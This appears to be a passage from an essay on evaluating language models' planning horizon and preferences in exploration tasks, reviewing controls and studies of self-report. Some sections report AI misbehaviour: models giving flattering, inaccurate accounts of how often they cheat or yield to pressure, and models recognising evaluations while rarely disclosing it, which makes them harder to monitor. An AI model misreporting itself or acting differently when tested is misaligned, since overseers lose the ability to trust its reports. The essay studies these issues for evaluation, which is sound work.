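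The evaluator can also do the calculation for the model. Suppose a version of the chocolate task asks the model to choose between tools, and the familiar tool earns 10 points per job. The prompt could state that over ten jobs, trying the new tool first earns 123 points on average, while staying with the old one earns 100. If this changes the model's choice, the model was willing to pursue the higher total but hadn't worked out how. The result doesn't show whether it left out the value of information or looked too few steps ahead.

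Training can also leave a model with a habit. The small Gemma model's copying is the clearest example, and Schmied and colleagues suspect that it comes from training on text, because systems trained to imitate show similar copying. Such a habit should get stronger the more often an option appears in the prompt. It should weaken if the evaluator replaces the history with a short summary, and disappear when there is no history to copy. The early commitment that Chen and colleagues found is harder to remove by summarising the history, because those models saw only summaries.

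A model with a stable preference should choose the same option in fresh runs and when the wording or the option's position changes, and it should give up some points to get that option. It should also switch if another option offers enough points. If a model picks "Highest Reward" for 25 points after seeing that another option gives 75, the evaluator can raise the 75 to 750 and then 7,500. A model that prefers the name for its own sake may eventually switch, while one that isn't using the numbers will not.

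A model may also appear to prefer an option because of how it understands its task. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (March 2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues had 175 people play a potion-brewing game, and gave the same game to Centaur and four general-purpose models (Qwen3 32B, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5). On each of 144 turns, the player picked one of six potions and tried to find its recipe. Players weren't rewarded for learning new recipes, but the people gradually explored several. Most of the models either kept brewing a potion whose recipe they had already found or did surprisingly badly.

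The researchers' conclusions held when they replaced the names in the game with invented words, so familiar wording was not the main cause. But a model that interpreted its task as succeeding as often as possible would have had no reason to learn a second recipe, however patient it was. An evaluator should therefore state the goal before treating this kind of repetition as short-sighted.

### Controls for an evaluation

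Each control in the table changes one feature of the task. The last column shows what the evaluator can rule out if the model still chooses the same option, assuming it has read and believed the prompt.

| Control | If the model's choice changes | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names with random strings | The wording supplied a belief or a liking | Rules out the names as the main cause |
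| Swap the names of the options | The model was following the name | Rules out attachment to a name |
| Swap the positions of the options | The model was following the position | Rules out a position habit |
| State more remaining trials | Rules out planning only one step ahead, if the model then uses what it learns | Rules out a patient model with a moderate preference and accurate beliefs |
| State the odds of a good result | It had a pessimistic belief | Rules out pessimism about those odds |
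| Force enough samples to show that the alternative is better | It lacked information | Rules out ignorance of the alternative's value |
| Tell the model to explore | Rules out an inability to try other options | Rules out the lack of an instruction as the main cause |

The evaluator has to vary the number of trials as well as state it. In the example with two tools, trying the new one is worthwhile if at least three jobs remain. The evaluator could run the same prompt with one, two, three and ten jobs left. A model that tries the new tool only when more jobs remain is using the horizon. One that tries it even on the last job may habitually try new things, and one that never tries it needs further tests.

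Forced samples can create the habit the evaluator is trying to detect. If the prompt lists ten results from the new tool and two from the old one, a model that copies the most frequent option will switch to the new tool, whatever the results were. Listing equal numbers of results, or giving only each tool's average result and number of trials, reduces this risk.

An instruction to explore is the hardest control to interpret. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) compared two nearly identical prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5. Both were instructions to maximise reward, one "by pulling" the arm most likely to succeed and the other "by finding out" which arm that was. Models often settled early on a worse arm with the first wording, and the second significantly improved exploration.

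Austin and colleagues tried a warning that names might be misleading, both alone and with the instruction "Make sure to explore". With swapped ranks in the clothing game, the warning alone reduced Qwen's loss only from 0.90 to 0.78, but adding the instruction reduced it to 0.19. OLMo, which had barely explored even with random strings, tried all three options once it had the instruction. It could gather and use the information, but hadn't done so on its own. As the researchers point out, the instruction settles whether to explore, so we can learn little about the model's foresight from the improvement.

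The instruction also works less well when the model has to judge how much to explore. In Choi and colleagues' larger experiments, several agents repeatedly chose which peers to consult. Prompting them to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than picking peers at random. The agents had to decide when to stop testing unreliable peers, which is much harder than trying three fixed options once each.

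Because results vary randomly, the evaluator needs many runs of each version. If a model never explores in ten runs, its true rate of exploring could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 100 such runs, the upper limit is 3 per cent. Combining controls also helps, for example by varying the number of trials with both the original names and random ones. If the number of trials affects how much the model explores only when the names are random, the original wording was probably hiding the model's ability to plan.

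Stronger models have since appeared, and these failure rates may not apply to them. The controls don't depend on a particular model, but a model that recognises an artificial task as a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

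## Asking language models about their own choices

Suppose a language model has sent ten jobs to a familiar tool and has never used the new one. When an evaluator asks why, the model answers that the familiar tool was reliable and that too few jobs were left to justify trying the new one. The model could give this answer whatever had led to its choices, so the answer doesn't show that it looked ahead.

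When a language model is asked why it made a choice, its answer might draw on the internal process that produced the choice. The model might also infer a reason from the transcript, as any reader could, or repeat what people often write about patience and caution. An evaluator who already has the transcript learns something new about the model's horizon only in the first case.

Inference is easy to mistake for self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes language models reporting their own *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their output is. Song and colleagues found that the reports followed the style of the text the models had written, whatever the actual setting. A different model could work out the temperature just as well from the same text.

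To test whether a model is inferring its reasons from the transcript, an evaluator can edit the transcript before asking about its choices, much as the choice-blindness experiments swapped the photographs. If the edited transcript shows ten jobs sent to the new tool and the model explains those choices as fluently as its real ones, its explanations probably come from the transcript. A model with some access to its own tendencies might object that it would not have chosen that way.

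Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard for introspection. A model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. They re-examined tasks in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well. A reliable report can still be useful for measuring a horizon without meeting this standard. But an evaluator who doesn't know why a report is accurate can't be sure it will stay accurate in a new situation.

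### Models that predict their own choices

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They gave a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without writing out any reasoning, some property of the answer it would give, such as its second letter or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then ran the model on the same prompt in a separate conversation.

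The researchers trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, then trained a second model on the same kind of examples about the first. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.6 per cent when Llama predicted it. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

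Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so its predictions were not just repeating what it had learned about itself.

These abilities were limited. Before the special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises this as an objection and adds that such comparisons should control for how similar the two models are. Even after training, the models failed when the answer was long, such as a film review. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would drop an answer when challenged. Llama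 was right about itself 74.5 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent.

Predicting a choice is also different from explaining it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then report the property it was asked about. A model could do this without knowing its reasons. In the ten-trial chocolate task, the patient agent with c = 18 and the one-step agent with c = 10 would both correctly predict that they would choose chocolate.

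### Reporting a tendency learned in training

Researchers have tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices by training tendencies into them and then asking about those tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky or cautious decisions that never named the tendency. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained on risky decisions described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". This result is relevant to why a model doesn't explore, because caution about risk is close to one explanation for avoiding an untried option.

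Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked language models to describe their choices in numbers. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats that differ in five ways, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 of each character's choices. The training data did not include the weights.

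After training, the researchers used new choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each feature. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports barely correlated with these estimates (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense couldn't explain the trained models' accuracy. Training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters not covered by those examples.

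The same training improved the models' reports about choices for which they had learned no special weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This result is harder to interpret because ordinary weights are easier to guess. Most people like natural light, so a model could report a positive weight on light without using any information about its own choices. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected at all. Learning to choose by certain weights may simply have taught them to report those weights as well.

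### Training in a known horizon or a known taste

This method suggests the strongest test of whether a model can distinguish its horizon from its preferences. The evaluator trains one copy of a model on the choices of the patient agent with c = 18 and another on those of the one-step agent with c = 10, without mentioning patience or the value of chocolate. In a new conversation, the evaluator asks each copy how many evenings ahead it considers and what sure reward would make it give up chocolate. The evaluator can then score both answers against the correct ones.

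The training choices must distinguish the two agents. If they all came from the original ten-trial task, both copies would learn from identical refusals and have no difference to report. The evaluator could add the two tasks on which the agents choose differently: 30 trials with a prize of 20 and a single trial with a prize of 40.

The evaluator could train two more copies, one for a patient agent with c = 10 and one for a one-step agent with c = 18, to show whether the reports are specific. Two copies with the same taste should report the same value for chocolate even if their horizons differ. The evaluator should also compare the reports with each copy's measured behaviour, as Plunkett and colleagues did, in case the training did not fully work.

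The evaluator also needs many trained copies. If half of the copies are patient and every copy claims to be, about half of the answers will be correct, however often the evaluator repeats the question. With 20 separately trained copies, guessing would identify the horizon correctly in 15 or more of them only about 2 per cent of the time.

No published experiment seems to have checked whether language models can correctly report if a choice came from a short horizon or a strong preference. The experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closest, and it could be adapted by making the delay before delivery one of the five features. This would test whether a model can report a known dislike of waiting, but not whether it can report a short look-ahead, because the choices between flats required no planning. A short look-ahead may also be harder to report than the weight given to a feature, because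 the model would have to report that it never considered later steps.

Researchers can train or steer a model towards a known preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) changed the preference of a small model, Qwen3-4B, between short-term and long-term options without retraining it. While the model was running, they added a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of internal activity. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

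An evaluator could steer a model in this way and ask whether it is patient. But the vector also shifted the model's open-ended writing from urgent problems to long-term strategy, so a model might call itself patient only because the vector makes it write about the long term. The evaluator could check by asking the steered model how patient some other agent is. If steering changes that answer just as much, the model is not reporting anything about itself.

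### General self-descriptions

Most evaluators will test a model whose horizon nobody chose. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine such models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as cheating on tasks and giving in to pressure. They asked each model how often it would behave in a certain way in different situations, then compared its answers with measured rates.

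When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predicted and actual rates was 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24. But the correlation with a model's actual rates was higher for its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), and higher still for the average of other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). The models' answers mostly described how AI assistants tend to behave. The larger, more advanced models were no better at identifying what was particular to them.

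The models' answers about themselves were also flattering. For behaviours that are harmful at a high rate, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure, Llama 3.3 70B answered 0 per cent for every subject. None of the nine evaluations measured exploration, but a model could be expected to describe itself as patient and curious, traits that people value in an assistant.

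*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict what it would do, and helped more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation of one particular answer may contain information that a general self-description lacks. An evaluator could use the same approach here by giving an outside model the transcript, with and without the explanation, and comparing how well it predicts the choice in a longer task.

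Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separated models' preferences from their beliefs before comparing the preferences they stated with the choices they made. They gave models medical cases and asked, in separate conversations, how likely the illness was and whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. From these answers they estimated how heavily each model weighed the harm of a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the models to state these weights.

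A model's stated preferences can imply a different decision from the one it makes. Suppose a model puts the chance of illness at 20 per cent and cannot defer. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose the illness whenever the chance is above 10 per cent. If a missed illness is only three times as bad, the chance must be above 25 per cent. A model that reports a ratio of nine but acts on a ratio of three will therefore not diagnose the illness, although its reported ratio implies that it should.

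| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it reported | Decisions that fit the costs estimated from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The estimated costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the models' decisions. Still, 24 per cent is worse than picking at random among three possible decisions. Asking the models about costs for a specific case helped little, and the figures ranged from 28 to 60 per cent.

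Studies of stated and revealed preferences differ in whether models must act on their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' answers to general questions with their decisions in detailed scenarios. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that such scenarios are still hypothetical, so they had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. A model may therefore avoid a new tool because using it means more tedious work, so an evaluator should make the work equal for the tools being compared.

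### How steeply do models discount?

Several studies have asked language models about money now versus money later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

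By contrast, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's on a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. The models' rate (k) was below 0.005 per day, so a payment would have to be delayed by more than 200 days to lose half its value to them, compared with about 77 days for people. Writing out its reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient. The studies used different models and questions, so the change since 2024 doesn't necessarily mean models have become more patient.

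A fitted discount rate may also describe choices that have no orderly pattern. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting rose or the delay shortened. A model whose choices do follow a smooth hyperbolic curve could be copying the pattern from the many published studies of hyperbolic discounting in people.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models use a stated deadline. In 960 prompts, models chose between an investment that paid $20,000 in six months and one that paid at least $100,000 in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the six-month option met the deadline. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half of the time, and its choice depended mostly on which option was listed first. Of the 30 models tested, only the most advanced, including the Claude models and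 GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. A model can therefore appear patient on a questionnaire because it ignores the deadline.

### Asking a question, then running it

An evaluator can check what a model says it would do in a situation by putting it in that situation. Suppose a model with ten jobs left refuses to try a new tool, in a task with the same rewards and odds as the chocolate task. The evaluator asks one fresh copy which tool it would use first with fifty jobs left, and gives another fresh copy the fifty jobs. With fifty trials left, all six agents in the chocolate example would try the alternative except the two with a short horizon.

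| Answer about fifty jobs | Choice with fifty jobs | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Would try | Tries | The answer is accurate, and the model looks more than one step ahead |
| Would try | Refuses | The model can describe the better plan but doesn't follow it |
| Would refuse | Tries | The model responds to the number of jobs without reporting that it does |
| Would refuse | Refuses | The answer is accurate, and a short horizon is likely unless the model ignored the number |

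The copy that answers the question and the copy that makes the choice must not share a conversation, because a model that has just promised to explore may do so for consistency. Both should also have the same opportunity to reason. If only the copy answering the question can work through the calculation, its answer shows what the model can calculate, while the other copy's choice shows what the model does without calculating.

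Models vary from run to run, so an evaluator needs more than one answer and one choice. Suppose a model estimates that it would try the new tool in 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of runs with 3, 10, 20 and 50 jobs left, but it does so in 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The estimates correlate perfectly with the choices, but each is 50 percentage points too high, so the evaluator should check both the correlation and the size of the error. The evaluator should also ask the model how often AI agents in general would try the tool. If that answer predicts the model's choices equally well, the test has not shown that the model has any special knowledge of itself.

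The evaluator can test an explanation by using it to predict the result of one of the controls in the previous section. For example, if "There were too few jobs left" is the real reason, adding jobs should change the choice.

Telling a model the true odds is a less clean way to control for a pessimistic belief than it seems. When Yamin and colleagues gave models the true probability of illness, the models also began to treat deferring as worse. Predictions of how much the information would help were poor when they assumed that only the models' beliefs had changed (a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement). The correlation rose to 0.75 when the predictions also allowed for a change in how bad the models considered deferring. If a model tries the new tool after learning the odds, it may have been pessimistic, or the number may have changed how it approached the decision.

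Once the evaluator has run the fifty jobs, the model's prediction adds no information about how it behaves in that case. Predictions are more useful for tasks that are too long or expensive to run, but these are also the hardest to predict. Binder and colleagues' models failed at predictions involving long answers, and Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict one kind of behaviour didn't broadly improve its predictions of others. A model's accurate predictions about fifty jobs are therefore weak evidence that its predictions about five thousand are right.

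### Wording and awareness of being tested

Small changes to a question can alter both choices and answers. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third option that was clearly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the first two to the other. These effects rarely reversed a choice unless the options were almost equally attractive, but that is often when tests of horizon work best. The evaluator should therefore ask each question with the options in both orders and measure the switching point under several wordings.

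The answers a model is allowed to give also affect the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that models' stated preferences matched their forced choices in detailed scenarios much better when the models could give a neutral answer while stating their preferences. When they could also stay neutral in the scenarios, the agreement disappeared because many models consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference". The wording of a prompt can also make a model choose more patiently. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

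A model that recognises a bandit task as a test might explore because it knows the textbook solution, or choose short-term rewards because it infers that the evaluator wants a myopic system. Asking the model what it would choose and then running the same task wouldn't reveal this, because the model could recognise the test both times. Its answer and its choice would agree but poorly predict its behaviour in real use. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls can't detect this problem.

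The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving systems are weakening. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the think tank IAPS, cites the Institute's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. If both figures describe the same interactions, and the model disclosed its awareness only when it was right, it recognised the test in about 79.5 per cent of the interactions where it disclosed nothing, so its silence is almost no evidence that it took the task to be real.

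A test works better when it resembles ordinary work. The evaluator can place the choice between two tools inside a real coding job, vary how many similar jobs remain, and compare the results with those from an obvious bandit task. If the number of remaining choices affects what the model picks only in the bandit task, the model can plan ahead when the task calls attention to planning but doesn't do so in its usual work.
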